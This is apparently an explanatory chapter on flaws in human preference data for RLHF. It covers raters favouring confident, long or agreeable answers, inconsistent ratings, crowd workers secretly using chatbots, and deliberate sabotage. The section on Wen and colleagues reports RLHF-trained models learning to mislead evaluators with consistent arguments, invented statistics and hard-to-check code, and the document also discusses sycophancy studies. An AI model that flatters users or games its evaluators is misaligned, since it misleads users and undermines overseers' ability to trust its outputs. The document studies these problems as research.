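Most of the checks in the previous section identify raters who are careless or disagree with the others. A careful, honest rater passes these checks but may still prefer the worse answer without noticing why. To test this, researchers have changed one feature of an answer, such as its tone, to see whether ratings of its other qualities also change. They have also compared raters' verdicts with answers known to be right, and asked the same people the same question twice to find out whether they had a preference at all.

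### Confident and long answers

A single quality score doesn't show how the rater weighed an answer's faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, while a second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Most of the texts came from language models. A refusal to answer lowered the score the most. A factual error or a misstatement of the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

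The second group may also have missed errors, and a further experiment tested whether tone affected how many they missed. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and others that varied the complexity of the language. Crowd workers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

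| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained on the crowd's marks would therefore rank the three styles in the wrong order. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so chance could explain some of the differences within their column, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

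In the first experiment, the researchers slipped in responses that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. The instructions also told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They received £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

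How the researchers pooled the marks may have hidden more errors. They took the most common of four workers' answers and averaged the answers in a tie. If each worker independently noticed 30% of the errors, this rule would register about 22% of them. Flagging a response whenever any of the four reported an error would catch 76%, but would also cause more false alarms.

More assertive responses also received higher quality scores (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores. They treat this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. They consider the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

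Raters in the same study preferred longer responses, until the responses became repetitive. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to a verbose, chatty style. There is less evidence on formatting. Hosking's workers marked only whether a response broke the prompt's formatting instructions, which doesn't show whether raters prefer a response for its headings and bullet points alone.

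### Answers that agree with the user

It is harder to test whether ratings favor agreement than whether they favor a certain tone, because agreeing is often right. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good answer agrees. A preference for agreement is a problem when the user is wrong, since training on it could produce the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

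In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's stated beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowd worker's choice when the others were equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

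No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, but workers also favoured truthful answers. By the formula in the first section, a 56 to 44 split produces a gap of 0.24 between two rewards, compared with 2.20 for the clear preference in the rice example. A gap that small will rarely outweigh an obvious mistake, but it could determine which answer gets the higher reward when raters can't judge quality.

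The same researchers tested this directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for misconceptions that an Anthropic model, Claude 2, had rated as more likely to be true. The comparison favoured the false replies, because the researchers used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 drafts. RLHF also selects for high reward, however, so this advantage is realistic. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measured how well false arguments persuade people who don't already believe them. Flattery might add to the effect with real users who do.

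The reward model used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. But when Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among drafts from one model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. A reward model can therefore score agreement higher in some comparisons without making an agent more sycophantic overall.

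*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on newer data and took account of whether the user was right. Besides HH-RLHF, it used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. An AI model judged whether each user's claim was correct and scored how far each answer agreed with it. The model's verdicts matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

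| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF result is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset three years earlier. The newer study found that some of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, so the preference is weaker evidence that crowds reward flattery.

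The result for Chatbot Arena in the bottom row is more worrying. Its voters judge replies to their own claims, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers play the part of users and may care less about being told they are right. This could explain the difference, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even correct labels can mislead a reward model, which may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the dataset make valid claims.

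### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

RLHF changes a model's answers to suit these biased ratings, which could make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people could judge a model's answers before and after this training.

The experiment had three versions. In the first two, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for one of two answers. The first version's reward model was trained on judgments of such arguments by people who had no time limit, and the second's was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the third version, a model wrote computer programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

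Thirty-five experienced readers judged the arguments and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written an answer. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, raters' judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
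| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models got hardly any more answers right, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, and one began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read. Evaluators approved one of its programs that passed all the tests they wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed on the evaluators' tests.

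Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take roughly 15 minutes to read. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the correct answers instead, it misled evaluators far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused the result.

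In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs had made the original study's training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original design was also limited because Llama 2, the model that answered the questions, can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, fewer than the average passage contained. When the relevant part of a passage doesn't fit, training can't easily make the model's answer more accurate, though it can still make its argument more persuasive.

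Chandna and colleagues call their evidence incomplete, and they don't appear to have tested the other two versions. Their criticism concerns what ordinary RLHF does to a model, so it doesn't change the finding that rushed evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments for them were consistent and confident.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the wider concern. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and the use of true statements to mislead.

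### Whether the rater has a preference at all

In the studies above, raters judged facts, so the researchers could compare their judgements with the truth. Many preference labels concern tone, politeness or harm, which have no such standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, contrary to developers' usual assumption, a label often doesn't even reflect what the rater thinks, because the rater had no opinion until someone asked for one.

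These tests draw on six decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that these people had no settled view, and their answers became known as non-attitudes. Experiments have also found that people form some preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Patients and doctors, for example, may respond differently to a 90% chance of survival than to a 10% chance of death.

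Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from no signal to a strong one, and recommend treating each type differently.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot, which depends on the context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
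| Measurement artefact | A misread task or a faulty form | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste | Train on it |

To check whether a rating reflects a genuine preference, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should stay consistent across all four tests. However, the tests can't detect raters who consistently interpret the question differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test.

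The researchers applied the first two tests to PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. It contained 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these conflicts, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

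These categories partly reflect the researchers' definitions. They call a conflict a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so greetings fall into that category by definition. The 25 cases are a share of the conflicts, not of all ratings. PRISM participants usually saw several replies to an opening message together, so a greeting's score may also have depended on the other replies.

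In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's control system, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The wording may have caused that difference, but a mistake in entering the rating would look the same in the data.

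The most consequential finding is that inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they are the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.)

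If inconsistency were only random noise, inconsistent raters shouldn't be more lenient. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. A strict rater who gives every dangerous prompt 95 to 100 can never contradict herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Dropping raters at random would also change the majority verdict on prompts with nearly even votes, so some of the 18.6% would occur under any filter.

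Inattention could also explain the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and subject. They leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce a better reward model. Stiennon's team at OpenAI found that discarding doubtful labels generally made their reward model worse, but their raters were judging summaries, where the better answer is often clearer.

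### Disagreement as error or as information

Some datasets, including DICES, PRISM and the newer Community Alignment, record who the raters are so that developers can study disagreement instead of removing it. In DICES, dozens of people rated each chatbot conversation for safety, and the dataset includes details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM links people's scores to a survey about their backgrounds and views.

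An invented example shows what such records add. A 24-year-old tells an agent that her parents object to her moving to another city, and the agent encourages her to go anyway. One hundred raters say whether this advice is harmful, and answer again a month later. Seventy of them come from a group that values independence. Of these, 50 say both times that the advice is fine and 20 guess. The other 30 come from a group that values duty to parents. Of these, 22 say both times that it is harmful and 8 guess. If the guesses split evenly, a developer would get these results:

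| Method | Raters counted | Share who call the advice harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 36% |
| Drop raters who disagree with the majority | 64 | 0% |
| Drop raters who change their answer | 86 | 34% |
| Separate estimates for each group | 100 | 14% in the first group, 87% in the second |

Majority vote labels the advice as fine, but that label depends on whom the developer recruited. If 70 raters had come from the second group and 30 from the first, 65% would have called the advice harmful. The filter based on disagreement removes nearly everyone in the second group, which makes the verdict unanimous. Dawid and Skene's method could have a similar effect over many such items by giving the second group low accuracy scores.

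The consistency filter does much less damage. It removes half of the guessers and makes the difference between the groups clearer, at 8% against 92%. A developer can therefore filter out noise and keep disagreement if they judge each rater against that rater's own earlier answers, not the crowd's.

People who want to keep all the ratings can argue that a consistency filter is not neutral either. Someone reading in a second language may change her answer because of an unfamiliar phrase, and a thoughtful rater may change her mind. In PluriHarms, a consistency filter made the verdicts stricter, so it would have given lenient people less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and ideology explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so such a filter is less likely to exclude a particular group, though it could still exclude a viewpoint that no demographic category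 captures.

Keeping every rating leaves random errors in the data. Averaging over a large group reduces these errors, but many projects collect too few ratings for that. Ten raters spread evenly over five countries would give two per country, and we could learn almost nothing about their countries from a disagreement between two people. The problem is worse for a developer who trains a separate model of each rater's taste, because the model will treat random errors as part of that taste, even when someone scored the same greeting at 10 and 100.

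A consistent difference between two groups' ratings doesn't prove that their values differ, because the groups may have understood the question differently. For example, when asked whether advice to a daughter is harmful, one group may consider harm to her and the other harm to her family. In that case, the developer should ask raters about each harm separately. If the groups understood the question in the same way and still disagreed, no statistical method can determine which advice the agent should give. The developer has to decide, and might have the agent explain both considerations or ask the user what matters to her.

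### What might help careful raters

None of these studies tested the obvious remedy for rushed judgements, giving raters more time, by comparing different time limits for the same task. In Wen's experiment, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers about passages, which suggests that slow reading by several people can produce good labels, at a much higher price. One of the reward models was also trained on judgements made without a time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing, although the bugs that Chandna and colleagues describe may have contributed.

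Access to sources helps only if raters use them. Hosking's workers could search the web but still missed most factual errors, and Anthropic's workers preferred replies with broken links, even though they could have clicked the links to check them. Paying by the hour, or asking raters to paste in the passage that supports a claim, might get them to check sources. Sharma's workers had no access to sources, so their judgements are a poor guide to what people with a search engine would choose.

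Specialist raters should catch more technical errors, but the programmers in Wen's study approved nearly half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training, even though they could run them. The study didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Specialists also can't settle questions of taste, which may be one reason the experts in MultiPref disagreed on half the pairs.

Asking raters about each quality separately has produced mixed results. Hosking's workers correctly marked responses to the wrong prompt as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, though being off topic shouldn't affect either. Their general impression influenced the specific marks. But workers who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely. Asking about accuracy first could therefore make a preference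 label depend more on accuracy, even if the rater still misses some mistakes.

How well raters agree depends on the question. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), workers who had passed a test looked for two kinds of factual error in summaries. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, which add something the source doesn't support, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which distort the source's content. People seem to find tone easier to judge. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers chose three raters from 15 candidates for each language and asked them how certain a model's responses sounded. Individual raters matched the agreed category 79% to 93% of the time. A developer could use such ratings to check whether a reward model favours confidence regardless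 of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues note that most methods for helping human evaluators, such as AI-written criticism or debates between models, have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. They tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flaws deliberately planted in another model, but it did little better than chance on programs written by their own model.

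An easier approach improved the reward model instead of the raters. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and an acknowledgement from the assistant, to each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. The modified reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies than the original. It was still much less reliable than an ideal judge that always selected the truthful reply, and someone would need to check that it hadn't started to reward disagreement with users who were right.

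## Raters who use AI, guess or sabotage

Some raters ask a chatbot for the answer, click without reading, or choose the worse reply on purpose. Researchers have measured AI use among crowd workers on one kind of writing task. The public evidence on AI use and sabotage by the people who train today's assistants comes mainly from leaked documents and workers who spoke anonymously to journalists.

### AI use in a summarising task

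In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure how many crowd workers were using tools like ChatGPT, about six months after it appeared. They paid 44 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study, so they also had summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed.

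Ready-made detectors did poorly on this material. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own detector on the human texts from the 2019 study and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. It classified 99% of held-out summaries correctly, and 97% when the summaries came from abstracts it had never seen.

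The detector then gave each of the workers' 46 summaries a probability of being AI-written. The probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs and doesn't include the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records provided a separate check. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human at the stricter cut-off. They had pasted text into the other 41, but often from the abstract itself. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, the detector classed 10 as AI-written, as one would expect if the workers had pasted from ChatGPT. Five typed summaries are too few to rule out false alarms, though, because a detector that wrongly flagged 40%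 of human summaries would still class all five as human about 8% of the time.

The estimate applies to a task that was unusually easy to hand over to AI. Summarising a medical abstract takes a person several minutes and ChatGPT a few seconds, and the worker can use the instructions as the prompt. A rater who only chooses between two replies saves less time, because she still has to copy the question and both replies into a chatbot. But many rating projects also ask for written reasons, criticism or test prompts, which are more like the summaries. AI tools have become better and more familiar since 2023, so the rate of AI use for such work could now be much higher.

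Preference labels are also harder to check than written summaries, because a click on A or B leaves no text for a detector to analyse.

### Asking workers not to use AI

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for research. About a third of 168 workers appeared to use AI when nobody had told them whether they could. The researchers then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. They asked some groups to use their own words and others not to use AI. Some also saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, or worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table shows the estimated share who used AI.

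| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by almost half. The request alone lowered it by less than 4 points, but the share of workers who later admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. These figures are rough, with about 80 workers in each group, but they suggest that a request alone affects what people admit more than what they do. The researchers also identified 31 workers as ChatGPT users from stronger evidence, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it, so a survey asking raters about AI use would probably underestimate it.

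Preventing AI use had some drawbacks. Blocking paste makes AI less convenient, but it also removes one of the best clues that someone has used it. The AI summaries were also better by one measure, keeping 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones. Among summaries the detector classed as human, those by workers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords.

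But the AI summaries resembled one another much more than the human ones did. This loss of variety shows only across the whole batch, so a developer who checks texts one at a time could end up rewarding AI use.

### Automated respondents and people with a chatbot open

Survey researchers face a related problem with AI agents that fill in whole questionnaires by themselves. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that this was technically possible. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes Prolific's later test of a tool for detecting such agents. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times. The tool flagged all 125 of these responses and none of the 124 from people.

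The researchers also used the tool on real survey responses. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots in the test had done better than people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, concluded that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the tool caught only crude bots and missed capable agents. The tool's perfect score in the test makes it unlikely that it missed any of the five agents tested there, but doesn't show how well it would detect an agent built to evade it.

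Prolific paid for the study, and Gordon and one other author work there. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to take part, told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can verify the results because Prolific hasn't made the tool available. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and wasn't involved, called the work rigorous. Both can be right, because a study can be carefully designed and still use a tool that outsiders can't check. The participants had high approval ratings, so the low rate may not hold for a less selected crowd.

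Even a perfect version of this tool might not help with raters. When an agent completes a survey, the software operating the page may leave traces in its timing or movements. A rater who reads the question, asks a chatbot on her phone and clicks its choice operates the page as people ordinarily do. The test compared surveys completed by chatbots with surveys completed by people, and had no group of people who consulted a chatbot. Pinzón and Gordon both think unreliable human respondents are a bigger problem for surveys than autonomous agents, and Pinzón counts people who use chatbots to answer among those respondents.

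### Accounts from inside AI training projects

In June 2026, New Scientist interviewed workers who used chatbots in AI training jobs despite being forbidden to. According to HuffPost Greece, a worker whom the magazine called Alice said the practice was very widespread and that every company she had worked for tried to catch it. She told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. She said only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, according to an English excerpt posted by a forum user, Infrapink.

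Another worker, "Bob", had broken the rule himself before he was promoted to a job that included catching others who did. He worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, which used software that took screenshots of workers' screens at random moments. In them Bob saw ChatGPT open in other tabs, as well as folders whose names showed that workers had used it. Such screenshots would miss a chatbot used on a phone. A third worker, "Carol", first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. Later she used one chatbot to invent the scenarios she was supposed to write and another to produce the files that went with them.

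The accounts from OpenAI's suppliers are similar. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost work for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

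The guidance for contractors' reviewers forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because these tools are "not reliable". If contractors wrote 1,000 answers, 100 of them with AI, a detector that caught 60% of the AI answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag 60 answers written with AI and 45 written without it.

To detect AI use, reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, so that cheats don't learn what to hide. This also makes it harder for a wrongly suspected contractor to defend herself, and nobody has published how often the reviewers are wrong. If Alice's method works, reviewers mostly catch people who don't try to hide their AI use.

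These accounts establish that some raters use AI despite the ban. The workers had little to gain by inventing their stories, which fit both the guidance and Mercor's statement. It is unclear how common this is. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Journalists also look for people with such stories, and a worker who cheats may overestimate how many others do.

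The effect on the models is also uncertain. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that models can "collapse", or lose much of their ability, when trained on AI-generated content. He thought this unlikely in practice, because even 10% human data would prevent it. But he was discussing generated text rather than ratings. When raters copy a chatbot's choices, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes they are human ones. Developers sometimes use AI raters deliberately, but then they know the judgements come from AI. If many raters copy the same model, their labels also pass checks based on agreement, because they match each other.

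#### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Documents from Scale AI describe a project with more obvious failures. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc. into "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked contributors' degrees. The manager also said the team assigning work once sent 800 spammers into one group. Some people Scale removed came back by disguising their location.

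Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector, a type of tool that OpenAI's reviewers must now avoid. Memos also called for excluding all contributors from some countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have removed honest workers too.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received the data. The documents and this reply don't necessarily conflict, since spam can enter a project without reaching the client. The former manager thought there were too few people to track it all down. Finding out whether spam reached Google would take an audit of the data it received, and neither company has published one. Nvidia's results with Scale's raters show that Scale could deliver useful labels.

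#### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives more of the quotation, in which the contractor doubts that this makes much difference because hundreds of other people also rate responses.

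The doubt is reasonable if everyone does the same amount of work. If one of 300 equally active raters always chose the worse answer, the learned gap between the two answers in the rice example from the first section would fall only from 2.20 to 2.16. But a few people often do most of the labelling. In Anthropic's early project, the 20 or so busiest Mechanical Turk workers each produced, on average, about 4% of the data collected there. A saboteur with 4% of the labels would lower the gap to 1.85, and could reverse the order of two answers only where careful raters are almost evenly divided.

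Gold questions also make it fairly easy to catch someone who always picks the worst answer, but someone who does so only now and then looks like a mediocre rater. The contractor's account doesn't include the share of labels that were false or whether a quality check removed them, and one account isn't enough to tell how common such sabotage is.

### Do better conditions produce better labels?

Alice blamed the companies. She told New Scientist that if they wanted quality data, they should offer quality contracts instead of very low pay on projects that end without warning. Surveys and job advertisements support her description of the work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and included 15 longer interviews. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. About two thirds of the workers spent at least three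 hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. More than half of those with an official time allowance thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that some of Outlier's British advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and that pay for learning a new project could be even lower. Both organisations campaign on such issues, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer the union's survey. Neither measured whether badly treated workers produce worse labels.

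A few experiments have varied pay directly. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and asked 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to find them. All received 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more mistakes on average. A dollar with no conditions helped just as much, but cost more because everyone received it. In a further test, a bonus of five cents had little or no effect.

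Money also helped workers spot differences between pictures, but it helped little with copying out handwriting and had no measurable effect on transcribing speech in heavy accents. Workers already read 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only about 75% of the spoken words right, but those who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues concluded that pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort improves it. On that view, pay should help when a rater could check a doubtful fact but doesn't bother, and do little when she can't understand the code she is rating.

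Ho and colleagues promised some workers their basic pay for finding a single mistake. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Workers on Mechanical Turk usually risk losing their pay if the client rejects the work, and this risk seems to have kept them careful. But a guarantee on one short task is very different from a stable job, where people can learn the work and have a reason to keep their employer's trust.

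Clear instructions improved accuracy more than a bonus did in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023). In the experiment, 307 people on Prolific judged from 100 photographs whether wheelchair users could enter a building. One group had only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help, and got 74.9% right. A second group had incomplete rules and got 76.8%. The third had precise rules, such as requiring ramps to have a handrail, and got 85.6%. Offering a possible £3 bonus on top of a £4.50 base payment raised accuracy across the three groups only from 78.2% to 80.1%.

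The comparison is biased towards the rules, because one of the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. A worker given the general standard who accepted a ramp without a handrail may have judged sensibly and still been marked wrong. The bonus was also a fairly weak incentive, because workers earned it by getting at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen photographs right, and someone with 78% accuracy would do that about 62% of the time without trying harder.

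For a chat assistant, precise rules should likewise bring raters closer to whatever the developer wrote. This is valuable if a rule requires raters to open every link before judging a reply, but less clearly an improvement if it settles a matter of taste. The workers with precise rules also spent about 15% longer on each photograph than those with the general standard, so a developer who adds rules without extending the time limit may lose some of the benefit.

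These experiments support writing clearer instructions and paying more for tasks where effort improves the results. They don't test Alice's claim that better contracts would stop people from using chatbots, because nobody varied the contracts or measured AI use. High pay may not be enough. International Business Times Australia reports rates above $50 an hour for some of OpenAI's rating work, though the contractors who lost their jobs may have earned less. Bonuses may also work differently now. In 2015, a worker had to read the article more carefully to earn the extra dollar, but today she could paste it into a chatbot and ask for the spelling mistakes.

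## Chat agents that learned in public use, 2001 to 2022

Most of the raters discussed so far followed instructions. The four agents in this section talked to members of the public, who used them for their own reasons. Users trained two of the agents directly, and paid workers trained a third by voting on replies to users. It is still unclear what users taught the fourth, Microsoft's Tay.

Public use shows how often unpaid users give feedback and how some of them misbehave. It is less useful for explaining why feedback or quality changed, because the developers usually released one agent to everybody and had no second agent for comparison. Evorus is a partial exception.

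### Cobot, which kept a separate record for each user

LambdaMOO is a virtual house made of text, where people type what their characters say and do. Its Living Room usually held between five and twenty users. In 1999, researchers added Cobot, a program that appeared there as a character and answered questions about who talked to whom. Between May and October 2000, they also let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes the results.

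Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local game in which someone announced a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and others joined in. Any user could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. It also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment, because people were already using these commands on it. Cobot applied all feedback to its latest unprompted action, so a user who liked its answer to a question could accidentally reward an earlier roll call.

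Cobot learned from each user's rewards separately. For each user, it kept a set of weights linking features of the situation, such as how busy the room was, to each of the nine actions. It chose an action by mixing the policies it had learned for the people present. The researchers kept the rewards separate partly because they expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and didn't want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

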